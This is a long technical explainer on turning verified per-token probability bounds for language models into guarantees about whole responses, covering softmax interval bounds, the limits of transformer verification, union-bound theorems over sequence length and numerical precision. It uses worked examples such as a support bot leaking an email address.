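# From per-token probability bounds to guarantees about whole generated texts

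## What is a verified bound on a next-token distribution?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a decoding rule picks one. Neural-network verification, which grew out of the formal methods engineers use to check hardware and software, aims to prove that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. Most early work in the field concerned image classifiers, but in principle the same methods could show that a language model gives a particular next word a low probability for every prompt in some collection. However, users receive whole responses, which can take hundreds of steps. To work out what a proof about one step implies for a whole response, we first need to know exactly what it proves about that step.

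### How a language model generates text

The unit of generation is the token, often a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more, and emits one of them per step. Its choice depends on the context, which is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. One run of the network on a context, called a forward pass, yields one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials,

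p(b) = exp(z_b) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j),

where z_b is the logit of token b. The result is the next-token distribution for that context.

For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 2 and −1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

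A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a prompt leads to only one output. Sampling draws a token at random from the distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different outputs. Most systems that sample also have a temperature setting T, and they divide all logits by T before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the three toy tokens have probabilities 0.982, 0.018 and 0.00004, and at T = 2 they have 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057. A low temperature brings sampling close to greedy decoding, and a high one makes rare tokens more likely. Some decoders also sample only from the most probable tokens.

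After each step the new token joins the context and the model runs again. Generation stops when the model emits a special end token or reaches a maximum length. The probability of a complete response follows from the chain rule of probability. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write the probability that a model answers prompt p with the tokens t_1, ..., t_n as

μ(t_1 ... t_n) = P(t_1 | p) · P(t_2 | p, t_1) · ... · P(t_n | p, t_1, ..., t_(n−1)).

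Each factor in the product comes from a different forward pass on a different context. The definition uses the model's raw distributions, which correspond to sampling at temperature 1. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each of 200 tokens had probability 0.8, the whole response would have a probability of about 4 × 10^-20. Almost any particular long response is therefore extremely improbable, whether or not it is harmful, so the probability of one response is of little use for measuring risk. The useful quantity is the total probability of a whole class of responses.

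### Bad sets, risk and safety properties

Suppose a company's support bot must never print a certain employee's private email address. The bad set is the set of complete responses that violate this requirement, in this case all those that contain the address. The sequence-level risk of a prompt is the total probability of the bad set, which is the sum of the chain-rule products of all the responses in it.

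An oracle is a fixed procedure that determines which responses belong to the bad set by labelling each one as satisfying or violating the requirement. For the email address, a text search is enough. Wadhwa and colleagues require only that the oracle be deterministic and take nothing but the response as input. Their examples include string matches, static analysers for program code and learned classifiers. They define verification as computing the total probability P of the responses that satisfy the oracle. If generation has a maximum length, every response ends, and the sequence-level risk is 1 − P. Any guarantee is relative to the oracle. A simple text search would miss a response that spells the address out with "at" and "dot", so a bound based on that oracle would not cover it.

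Once the support bot's response contains the address, it is in the bad set, and no later token can change that, even if the bot apologises in the next sentence. A requirement whose violation later tokens cannot undo is called a safety property. This technical term has nothing to do with how dangerous the violation is. "Never use a swear word" is a safety property, but "Give a ticket number in every reply" is not, because the bot can still add a number to an unfinished reply.

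A response that violates a safety property goes wrong at one identifiable token. For the support bot, it is the token that completes the address. Several different tokens might complete it, since an address usually spans more than one token and the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way. If the bot has already written all but the last few characters, a verifier might try to prove that the completing tokens together have a probability of at most one in a million for every version of the prompt within some set.

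### What a verifier proves

A verification query has two parts, a set of inputs and a property of the output. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first verification method for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and its problem statement is a convenient template. The paper's network sorts sentences into two classes. The input set S contains every input that results from moving the embeddings of chosen words, the vectors that represent those words inside the network, by a distance of at most ε. The property is that the correct class scores higher than the other class. To verify it, we minimise the correct class's score minus the other class's score over S. If the minimum is positive, no input in S changes the decision.

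A bound on a next-token distribution has the same shape. Put the probability of token b in place of the score difference, and look for the maximum instead of the minimum. A verified bound is a number ε together with a proof that

p(b | x) ≤ ε for every x in S.

Testing cannot deliver this, however many prompts one tries, because a ball in embedding space contains infinitely many points.

The simplest input regions for text are balls and boxes around an embedding. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, prefer what they call semantic subspaces. They generate rewordings of a sentence, embed the sentence and its rewordings, and enclose the points in a rotated box. The convex hull would be the tightest enclosure, but computing it is infeasible in high dimensions. A region can also be a finite list, such as all sentences that can be made by replacing any of the words with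 one of its synonyms. Such lists grow fast (ten words with eight options each make about a billion sentences), but every member is a real sentence, whereas usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors inside a ball correspond to any sentence.

Verifiers differ in how they handle hard queries. The ones of interest here are all sound, meaning they never certify a false statement. A complete verifier also settles every query, given enough time, by either proving the property or producing an input that violates it. Complete verifiers translate the network into logical constraints or a mixed-integer program, or they split the region into smaller and smaller pieces until each is easy to verify (branch and bound). These methods are slow. Shi and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard even for a simple network with ReLU units, the standard piecewise-linear activation. An incomplete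 verifier is faster but may return "unknown". A third group of verifiers is not strictly sound and allows a small chance of error, typically 0.01 percent according to Casadio and colleagues.

Incomplete verifiers over-approximate a network's possible outputs by carrying upper and lower bounds through it one operation at a time, starting from the input region. Interval bound propagation carries only a range for each number. Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is the best-known implementation, carries linear functions of the input, which preserve some information about how the numbers vary together. These linear bounds lose precision at nonlinear operations, and transformers contain many multiplications between two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, when x and y each range over [−1, 1], the linear upper bound that Shi and colleagues derive for the product xy is x −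 y + 1. This bound never falls below xy, but at x = 1, y = −1 it equals 3, while the true product is −1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds the mirror-image bound, −x + y + 1, which is exact at that corner and loose at the opposite one. Its method searches for the best mixture of the two bounds for each multiplication.

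Errors of this kind accumulate from layer to layer. If the over-approximated output violates the property, the real output may still satisfy it, in which case the verifier has raised a false alarm. With probability bounds, the same failure produces a bound that is correct but too loose to help the company with the support bot. For example, the verifier might report that the completing token has a probability of at most 0.3 when the true maximum over the region is 10^-7.

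### From logit intervals to a probability bound

The last operation in the network is the softmax over the vocabulary, and its approximation is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the verifier has shown that, for every input in the region, the logit of each token j lies between l_j and u_j. These intervals determine an upper bound on the probability of token b.

Divide the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(z_b):

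p(b) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(z_j − z_b) over all other tokens j).

The right-hand side grows when z_b grows and shrinks when any other logit grows. The largest value within the intervals therefore occurs when token b has its highest permitted logit and every competitor has its lowest:

p(b) ≤ exp(u_b) / (exp(u_b) + sum of exp(l_j) over all other tokens j).

Swapping the roles of l and u gives the matching lower bound. If each logit in the toy vocabulary can vary by 0.5 in either direction, the third token, which has a nominal probability of 0.006, gets an upper bound of 0.016.

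Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves the same formula for the softmax inside attention layers and shows that it is exact, meaning that some choice of logits within the intervals attains it. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve the more general case of a weighted sum of softmax outputs. The extreme value always lies at a corner of the box that the intervals form. A box over K logits has 2^K corners, but sorting the weights narrows the candidates to K + 1, which can be checked in a single pass. For a set B of forbidden tokens, such as the different tokens that could complete the email address, the highest total probability comes from giving every token in B its upper limit and every other token its lower limit. This bound on the whole set is never worse than the sum of separate bounds for the individual tokens.

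Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method that uses only the intervals can give tighter bounds. Any remaining looseness must come from the intervals themselves or from information that intervals don't capture.

The cost of wide intervals is easy to state. Let every logit be uncertain by plus or minus d around its nominal value. In the worst case exp(z_b) grows by a factor of exp(d) and the exponentials of all competitors shrink by the same factor, so the odds of token b, p / (1 − p), grow by exp(2d). For a token with a nominal probability of one in a million this gives:

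| Uncertainty d of each logit | Growth of the odds | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0000074 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.000055 |
| 3 | 403 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.55 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.998 |

Each additional 1.15 of uncertainty in the logits raises the upper bound by a factor of about 10, until the bound approaches 1 and becomes vacuous. A sampling temperature T below 1 loosens the bound further, because dividing the logits by T widens their intervals, and the factor becomes exp(2d/T). At T = 0.5, an uncertainty of 1 has the same effect as an uncertainty of 2 at T = 1.

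Some of this cost is an artefact of the intervals. Suppose that all logits rise and fall together across the region, by up to 5 in either direction. The softmax ignores common shifts, so the true probability never changes. The interval formula still returns 0.02, because it allows the forbidden token to rise while its competitors fall, and no input does that. The remedy is to bound differences. If a verifier can prove that z_b − z_j ≤ m_j throughout the region for each competitor j, then

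p(b) ≤ 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−m_j) over all other tokens j),

and in the example this gives back the one in a million.

The same formula shows that a next-token bound is harder to certify than a classification, the task most verifiers were built for. For classification, a verifier only has to show that one logit stays above another, by any margin. To certify that a token's probability is at most 10^-6 when it has a single strong competitor, the verifier has to show that the competitor's logit exceeds the token's by at least 13.8 across the whole region. In a large vocabulary, many competitors can contribute, but the sum of their exponentiated margins still has to reach about 10^6.

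### How tight the bounds are on real transformers

How useful these bounds are depends on how narrow the logit intervals are for networks that people use. The early results covered small classifiers. Shi and colleagues (2020) verified sentiment classifiers with much tighter bounds than plain interval propagation gives. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) came closer to bounding probabilities, with a framework for verifying properties that are themselves probabilistic. One such property requires that a network shown an image unlike its training data give every label an expected softmax value below a threshold, for every noise distribution in a given class. This is an upper bound on output probabilities over a whole set of inputs, much like a next-token bound. The networks were image classifiers with randomness in their weights or units. For one trained on CIFAR-10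 images, the method raised the certified score for detecting unfamiliar images to 29 percent, from 0 with earlier methods.

Two later lines of work tried to reduce the looseness of these bounds. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) sought the exact smallest perturbation that changes a transformer's prediction, rather than a lower bound on its size. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced the linear bounds on the softmax with curved ones that fit it more closely. According to Rezazadeh and Davoodi, exact methods give complete answers on small instances but still do not scale to dense softmax attention.

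Rezazadeh and Davoodi's experiments show roughly how tight current bounds are. They use small attention models that classify images, and the region lets every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount. On a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 image patches as tokens and a pixel tolerance of 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3 percent of the correctly classified images. With the exact softmax step, this rose to 77.8 percent, and the average certified margin rose from −8.3 to 2.4. If these margins are read as differences of logits, the bound on the probability of the wrong class fell from 0.9997 to about 0.08. The best average margin they report for this task, 6.5, came from a 49-patch model at a tolerance of 0.02 and corresponds to a probability of about 0.0015. With ten classes and a tolerance of 0.03, their method certified 1.2 percent of the images. These networks are tiny, and the conversion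 to probabilities is rough because it starts from averages, but the resulting bounds are clearly far from one in a million.

The largest text models verified in recent work are still fairly small, and Liu and colleagues write that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage". They verify ten sentiment classifiers: transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact language encoder with four. Their regions perturb the embedding of a single word. Their optimised method performs about as well as the earlier state of the art on one-layer models, but its advantage grows with depth, and on six-layer models it certifies a radius up to 3.6 times as large. One would expect this if the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Their standard models simplify layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector inside a transformer, by leaving out the variance.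 Ataei's analysis suggests why this helps. Over a ball of inputs, a verifier that treats the variance one coordinate at a time overestimates the variance's second-order term by a factor of 767 at the width of GPT-2 small.

Ataei's experiments use GPT-2 small, an old but real generative language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A head lets one position in the text read from others. It compares a query vector at the reading position with a key vector at every position it can attend to, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to mix the contents of those positions. Ataei takes one head at a time, lets its input vectors vary by a small fraction of their length, and asks how far its output can move in a given direction.

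The heads are sensitive to small variations in the vectors. When every vector may vary by 1 percent, the score intervals give an upper bound on the weight of the most uncertain position that is about 14 times the lower bound in the median case. At 2 percent, the ratio is nearly 190. This uncertainty arises within a single head, before later layers add more.

Ataei then compares methods by how far their bounds overshoot the worst case, as a share of the output's true range. Interval propagation overshoots by 5.7 to 19 times that range, and Ataei calls it vacuous. CROWN does much better on the smallest regions, with a median overshoot of 8 percent when the vectors vary by 0.1 percent, but the overshoot reaches 217 percent when they vary by 1 percent. A new method based on conic optimisation, which treats which positions a head attends to and what it takes from them as one problem, stays at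 10 percent. However, it takes 22 seconds for a typical head, compared with one or two hundredths of a second for CROWN.

Part of the looseness is unavoidable for any fast method. Ataei proves that if the query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the worst case of one attention head is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within half a percent of the output's range on every instance, unless P = NP. These results don't apply when the allowed changes are lists of word substitutions, where an algorithm can find the exact worst case for one head over all combinations in polynomial time. The paper gives no such result for a stack of layers.

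Depth is the larger obstacle. To get through several layers, a verifier has to bound the curved part of each layer, which is what remains after subtracting the best linear approximation at the original input. Methods that handle one operation at a time in effect assume that every operation reaches its worst case simultaneously. On 132 such remainders from GPT-2, Ataei's theory predicted that this assumption would inflate the bound by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the prediction. The curved part is small when the region is small, so a bound on a tiny region can still be useful despite the inflation. But the inflation suggests that logit intervals narrow enough for the upper rows of the table will be hard to get for a full model on larger regions.

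Rounding errors are a separate concern when probabilities are this small, because a theorem about real numbers does not automatically cover floating-point calculations. In a preliminary run on small synthetic heads, Ataei found that the solver's upper bound was invalid on 230 of 60,154 instances because some input attained a higher value, by up to 0.00066. The final method adds a correction for this. An error of that size in a logit changes a probability by less than a tenth of a percent of its value. The same error in a probability computed directly would be 660 times the one-in-a-million probability that the verifier is meant to certify.

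None of these three works from 2026 bounds the next-token distribution of a complete generative model over an input region. Two of them study classifiers, and the proof in the third covers only one attention head. Wadhwa and colleagues analyse language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but only for one fixed prompt at a time, not over a region. For a fixed prompt, a single forward pass computes the next-token distribution exactly, up to rounding, so no verifier is needed.

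## How do per-token bounds add up over a sequence?

A response of T tokens takes T forward passes, and the contexts for later passes depend on tokens that the model has not yet sampled. For safety properties, a short theorem connects a bound on each step to a bound on the whole response.

### The theorem and its proof

A context is acceptable if the response so far does not violate the requirement, and reachable if the decoder can produce it from the prompt with positive probability. The per-step risk r(c) of an acceptable context c is the probability that the next token causes a violation. For the support bot, r(c) is the total probability of the tokens that would complete the email address.

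Suppose that r(c) ≤ e at every acceptable context the model can reach within T tokens. Then the sequence-level risk of a response of at most T tokens satisfies

risk ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ Te.

To prove this, let S_t be the probability that the response is still acceptable after t steps, so that S_0 = 1. A response that has already ended without a violation stays acceptable, with a per-step risk of zero. To be acceptable after t + 1 steps, a response has to be acceptable after t steps and then avoid a violation at the next one. If P(c) is the probability of reaching context c, then summing over all acceptable contexts after t steps gives

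S_(t+1) = sum of P(c) · (1 − r(c)) ≥ (1 − e) · sum of P(c) = (1 − e) · S_t.

Applying this T times gives S_T ≥ (1 − e)^T, so the risk, 1 − S_T, is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T. The simpler bound Te follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of a first violation at step t + 1 is S_t − S_(t+1), which is at most e · S_t and therefore at most e. Over T steps, these probabilities add up to at most Te.

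The proof does not assume that tokens are independent. Suppose a reply is equally likely to be formal or casual, depending on its first token. Formal replies never contain swear words, while casual ones have a 0.001 risk of one at each later step. The risk at every later step therefore depends on the first token. Over the next 1,000 tokens, the total risk is 0.63 for a casual reply and 0 for a formal one, so it is about 0.32 overall, which is below the theorem's bound of 0.63.

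The proof needs the bound to hold at every reachable context. A bound at the prompt covers only the first token. If a model samples from the full softmax, every token has a positive probability, so every acceptable context is reachable, including very strange ones. The bound must also apply to the distribution that the decoder samples from. For example, if a decoder keeps only the most probable tokens, with a combined probability of 0.9, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, it multiplies each one by about 1.11.

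The expression (1 − e)^T also appears in a popular argument that language models must fail at long outputs. If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right only 37 percent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, and objects that errors cluster, that most tokens become easier to predict as context accumulates, and that models often correct themselves midway. These objections don't affect the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on the risk. If the probability of a violation at later tokens is below e, the true risk is lower than the bound. Self-correction doesn't change the bound because later tokens cannot undo the violation of a safety property.

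An argument that long outputs must fail needs a lower limit on the per-step risk instead. Majumdar (2026) proves such a result in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. An output is acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within a tolerance, and the paper assumes that later tokens never reduce that distance. If every output still within tolerance has a probability of at least ε of exceeding it at the next step, then an output of L tokens stays acceptable with a probability of at most exp(−εL). The theorem above uses an upper limit on the per-step risk and Majumdar's result uses a lower one, but neither requires independence. If the per-step risk equals e at every context and every response has T tokens, the risk is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T, so no bound that uses only e and T can be tighter.

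### How small the per-step bound has to be

The table compares the two forms of the bound.

| Per-step bound e | Tokens T | 1 − (1 − e)^T | Union bound Te |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10^-3 | 10,000 | 0.99995 | 10 |
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.001 |
| 10^-6 | 10,000 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 10^-6 | 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10^-10 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

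As long as Te is at most 1, the union bound is at most 1.58 times the other form, and the two are nearly equal when Te is small. When Te exceeds 1, the union bound is above 1 and gives no information, since no probability can exceed 1. The other form stays below 1, but a guarantee that the risk is at most 0.99995 is hardly more useful.

For small δ, the per-step bound that a target δ requires is approximately δ/T (the exact expression is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)). A risk of one in a million over 10,000 tokens requires e = 10^-10. The required logit margin over a single strong competitor grows slowly with length, from 13.8 for one token to 23.0 for 10,000, and each further tenfold increase adds 2.3. But the verifier must prove this margin in every reachable context, and wide logit intervals make that harder. With an uncertainty of ±5 in each logit, the nominal probability would have to be below about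 5 × 10^-15.

Probabilities this small are also hard to compute accurately with ordinary computer arithmetic. Single-precision (32-bit) numbers can represent 10^-10, but the largest one below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^-8, so a program that adds up the probabilities of all permitted tokens and subtracts the sum from 1 cannot detect a risk of 10^-10. The 16-bit format called half precision rounds 10^-10 to zero. Its main alternative, bfloat16, can represent numbers that small but with few digits of precision. Its neighbouring values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit of that size can change its exponential by about 6 percent, in addition to any errors inside the network.

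The random number generator can also affect whether the bound holds. A simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of the interval contains it. If the draw has 24 random bits, it can only be a multiple of about 6 × 10^-8. A token with a computed probability of 10^-10 is then actually sampled with probability either zero or 6 × 10^-8, which is 600 times the bound. A correct proof about the softmax would therefore not describe the program that produces the text. Double precision and more random bits largely solve this problem for a target of 10^-10.

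Ten thousand tokens is not long for current reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists average output lengths on difficult mathematics problems, ranging from 19,900 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest group to 84,300 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the easiest. At 84,300 tokens, a target of one in a million requires e ≈ 1.2 × 10^-11, whereas 5 × 10^-9 would be enough for a 200-token chat reply. Systems that can also run software can use even more tokens. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), GPT-5.5 used 34,000 tokens per problem and DeepSeek V4-Pro used 240,000, although these totals may include software output that the model read rather than wrote.

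Not all of these tokens necessarily count towards T. If the requirement concerns only the visible answer, hidden reasoning tokens can't violate it, so they add nothing to the sum. This can make T much smaller. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives two problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest for school students, on which Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort produced 755 and 1,627 billed output tokens but showed only a short final answer. But the bound must still hold for the answer tokens after every chain of reasoning the model could have produced. If the requirement also covers the reasoning, or commands the model issues along the way, all of those steps count.

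### Banned sets, uneven bounds and many responses

If k tokens could complete a violation and the verifier bounds the probability of each by ε, then e = kε. If 20 tokens could complete the address, meeting the target of one in a million over 10,000 tokens requires a bound of 5 × 10^-12 on each, unless the verifier bounds their combined probability directly. The banned set may change from one context to the next, as long as its total probability never exceeds e.

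The bound may also differ between steps. If e_t limits the risk at step t in every reachable context, the same proof gives

risk ≤ 1 − (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)...(1 − e_T) ≤ e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_T.

Control engineers use the same inequality to plan a machine's movements under uncertainty. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), the controller can give each constraint its own permitted probability of failure, as long as these add up to no more than the total allowed. Dividing the total equally is simpler, but according to *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), it tends to be overly conservative when only a few constraints are ever violated.

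An uneven allocation could also help a text verifier. If 100 of the 10,000 steps are difficult and the verifier can only prove a bound of 5 × 10^-9 at each, a bound of 5 × 10^-11 at each of the other 9,900 steps still keeps the total just below one in a million. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a similar model of language model errors, in which reliability depends on a small number k of key tokens and the probability of a serious error is at most k times the error rate of those tokens. They cite an estimate that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they call their account "a synthesis, not a derivation". A verifier could use this idea only if it could identify the dangerous steps in advance, and the tokens that depend on distant context are not necessarily the ones that could violate a given requirement.

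A guarantee for one response weakens when applied to a service that produces millions. If each of M responses has a risk of at most δ, the probability that at least one is in the bad set is at most Mδ. This is the union bound again, so it holds even if users copy each other's prompts. At δ = 10^-6, a service with a million responses a day would average at most one violation per day. To keep the probability of any violation that day at one in a million, with 10,000 tokens per response, the service would need e = 10^-16, which is about the smallest gap below 1 that double precision can represent.

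### Random and unlimited length

So far T has been a maximum, but most responses end well before it. Let N be the number of tokens in a response. N is random, because it depends on when the model emits the end token. The theorem then has a version that uses the expected length:

risk ≤ e · E[N].

A violation at step t can only happen if generation reaches step t, which has probability P(N ≥ t). The first violation therefore falls on step t with probability at most e · P(N ≥ t). Adding up P(N ≥ t) over all t gives E[N], so the probability of any violation is at most e · E[N]. The steps don't need to be independent, and the length may depend on the text in any way, provided the decision to stop uses only what the model has already generated. A system that writes ten complete responses and then picks one does not meet this condition, but if all ten count as generated text, the bound is e times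 their total expected length.

If the limit is 64,000 tokens and the expected length is 8,000, using the expected length instead of the limit makes the bound eight times tighter. However, the expected length is harder to know. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), one model answered the same contest question in 3,725 tokens and again in 27,724. A minority of very long responses can dominate the average. Moon did not publish lengths but did publish costs, which depend heavily on length. For Claude Fable 5, the mean cost per call was about 22 cents, twice the median, and the most expensive of 30 calls cost almost 2 dollars. Some of this spread comes from differences between problems, but the theorem needs the expected length for a given prompt.

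An average over sampled responses is only an estimate and may miss rare, extremely long responses. Moon declined to report the 99th percentile of costs because 30 problems were too few to estimate it. A hard limit guarantees a maximum length, and models do reach it. In *DoubtLess* (2026), 13 percent of ordinary-decoding runs on contest problems reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Without a limit on length, a constant per-step bound e above zero eventually becomes useless, because 1 − (1 − e)^T approaches 1 as T grows. To obtain a guarantee for unlimited text, the verifier needs step bounds with a finite sum, and bounds that shrink towards zero don't always have one. If e_t = a/t for some positive constant a, the sum is 9.8a after 10,000 tokens and 14.4a after a million, and it grows without limit. If e_t = a/t², the sum never exceeds 1.65a. A target of one in a million then allows a bound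 of 6 × 10^-7 at the first step, but by step 10,000 the verifier has to prove a bound of 6 × 10^-15, far below the constant bound of 10^-10 that would be enough for a text of that length.

There is little reason to expect the risk to fall this fast in language models. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, found that accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped more steeply with length than a constant error rate would predict. But real systems have a maximum context length, which Epoch AI gives as 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude models. For a response of a million tokens, a constant bound of 10^-12 meets the target. This limit on length doesn't apply to a system that drops or summarises old text so that it can continue indefinitely.

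### Where the bound is loose

The union bound is often considered loose because in many applications the events overlap. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) makes this point about voltage limits in power grids: when a situation violates several limits at once, the sum counts it several times. A similar problem occurs in robot navigation, because a robot that overlaps an obstacle at one moment probably still does a moment later. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) therefore subtracts the joint probability of collisions in consecutive time segments from the sum, a correction based on Hunter's inequality.

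Text would have the same problem if we added up the wrong events. Suppose 1 percent of responses contain swear words, and each of those contains 20 of them. Adding the probability of a swear word at every position gives 0.2, although the risk is only 0.01. The proof avoids this by counting first violations. No response has two of them, so the events are disjoint, Hunter's correction is zero, and their probabilities add up exactly to the true risk:

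risk = sum of P(c) · r(c) over all acceptable, unfinished contexts c.

The looseness must therefore come from the upper limits that replace the terms of this sum. Replacing the probability that a response is still acceptable with 1 turns the exact form of the bound into Te, which loosens the bound by at most a factor of 1.58 while Te ≤ 1. Using the maximum length instead of the expected length loosens it more, perhaps by a factor of ten. Replacing r(c) with e usually loosens it by far the most, because it treats every context as if it were the worst one. The exact sum weights each context by the probability of reaching it, so the risk depends mostly on what happens along likely paths.

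The support bot shows how loose this can make the bound. Suppose the probability that it begins writing the email address is 10^-9 at each step, and the probability that it completes the address once only the last token is missing is 0.9. If it never stops in between, the risk over 1,000 tokens is roughly 1,000 × 10^-9 × 0.9, or just under one in a million. But the almost complete address is an acceptable context that the model can reach, so the smallest valid e is 0.9, and the theorem's bound is practically 1. A verifier with wide logit intervals would loosen the bound further, but even a perfect verifier's bound for that context would be at least 0.9.

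To bound the risk for a whole sequence, it would be enough to bound the average risk at each step. If h_t is the average per-step risk over the contexts that are still acceptable after t tokens, weighted by their probability, the exact risk over T tokens is 1 − (1 − h_0)(1 − h_1)...(1 − h_(T−1)). But calculating these averages directly means covering every context, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible continuations of two tokens and 125 trillion of three.

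A simpler remedy is to apply the theorem to an earlier event. For the support bot, we could count the response as a violation as soon as it begins the address. If the probability of that first token is at most 10^-9 in every context where the address has not yet begun, the risk over 1,000 tokens is at most one in a million, which is very close to the true value. This works only if the beginning is rare. If the address starts with the employee's first name, which the bot uses in ordinary replies, the new bad set includes many harmless responses and its probability may be large. Moving the event to a later token excludes those responses but brings back contexts in which the next step is very likely to cause a violation. Certificates that track the future risk of each context are designed to avoid this trade-off.

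## How do earlier sampled tokens change the risk of later ones?

Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next one, so random sampling early in a response determines which next-token distributions the model uses later. After only a few tokens, two responses to the same prompt can have very different risks of a later violation, even though neither contains one yet.

### A prompt with two branches

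Suppose a user asks a chatbot for something it should not provide, and one banned token puts a response in the bad set. The probability that the first token is the banned one is 10^-8. The first token opens a refusal with probability 0.99 and a compliant answer, say with the word "Sure", with probability 0.01. Neither opening is a violation. For each of the next 50 tokens, the risk stays at 10^-8 if the response opens with a refusal, but is 0.05 if it opens with "Sure".

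A compliant answer gets through all 50 steps without the banned token with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The total is therefore

risk ≈ 0.01 · (1 − 0.95^50) + 0.99 · 50 · 10^-8 ≈ 0.0092.

If we verified only the prompt and assumed that its bound of 10^-8 also held for later tokens, we would multiply it by 51 and get about 5 × 10^-7. The true risk is about 18,000 times higher. The union-bound theorem needs a bound for every reachable context, and the worst context has a risk of 0.05, so the union bound is 2.55, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The sharper form gives about 0.93, which is valid but 100 times the true risk.

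The bound at the prompt is correct, but almost all of the risk depends on the probability of a different token, "Sure", which no list of banned tokens would include. To keep the total risk below one in a million, the probability of "Sure" would have to be below about 5 × 10^-7.

In this example, the average per-step risk jumps from 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-4 after the first token, then falls to about 4 × 10^-5 by the last step, although no context has become safer. The average falls because compliant answers drop out when they produce the banned token, so refusals make up a growing share of the responses that are still acceptable. A fall in average risk with length is therefore weak evidence that long contexts are safe.

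### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning studied this feedback long before current language models existed. Imitation learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to copy an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each situation in the expert's recordings as a separate prediction problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a policy's actions affect which situations come next. For example, if a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, its camera soon shows a view of the road that is missing from a careful driver's recordings.

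Let e be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Until its first deviation, the policy has done exactly what the expert would do, so the first deviation happens in one of those situations. By the union bound, the chance of any deviation in T steps is therefore at most Te. After a deviation, the policy may be in situations the expert never visits, where e doesn't bound its error rate, so it could make a mistake at every remaining step. A deviation can therefore lead to up to T mistakes, and the expected number of mistakes is at most T · Te = T²e.

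With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the chance of any deviation is at most 0.1, but the bound on the expected cost is 100. Counting only the steps that remain after a deviation lowers this bound to about 50. If the policy always recovered immediately, the expected cost would be 0.1. Ross and Bagnell's example of this quadratic growth needs only three states, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024).

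The square does not carry over to sequence-level risk. A response is either in the bad set or not, so the total cost is at most 1 however long the response continues. The first half of the argument does carry over. Suppose that a per-step bound e holds only in some covered set of contexts. A response that ends up in the bad set either violates the requirement inside the covered set or leaves the set first, so

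risk ≤ Te + P(leaving the covered set).

In the two-branch example, covering the prompt and the refusals gives 5 × 10^-7 + 0.01, which is only 8 percent above the true risk. We left out the second term when we extended the prompt's bound to all 51 tokens.

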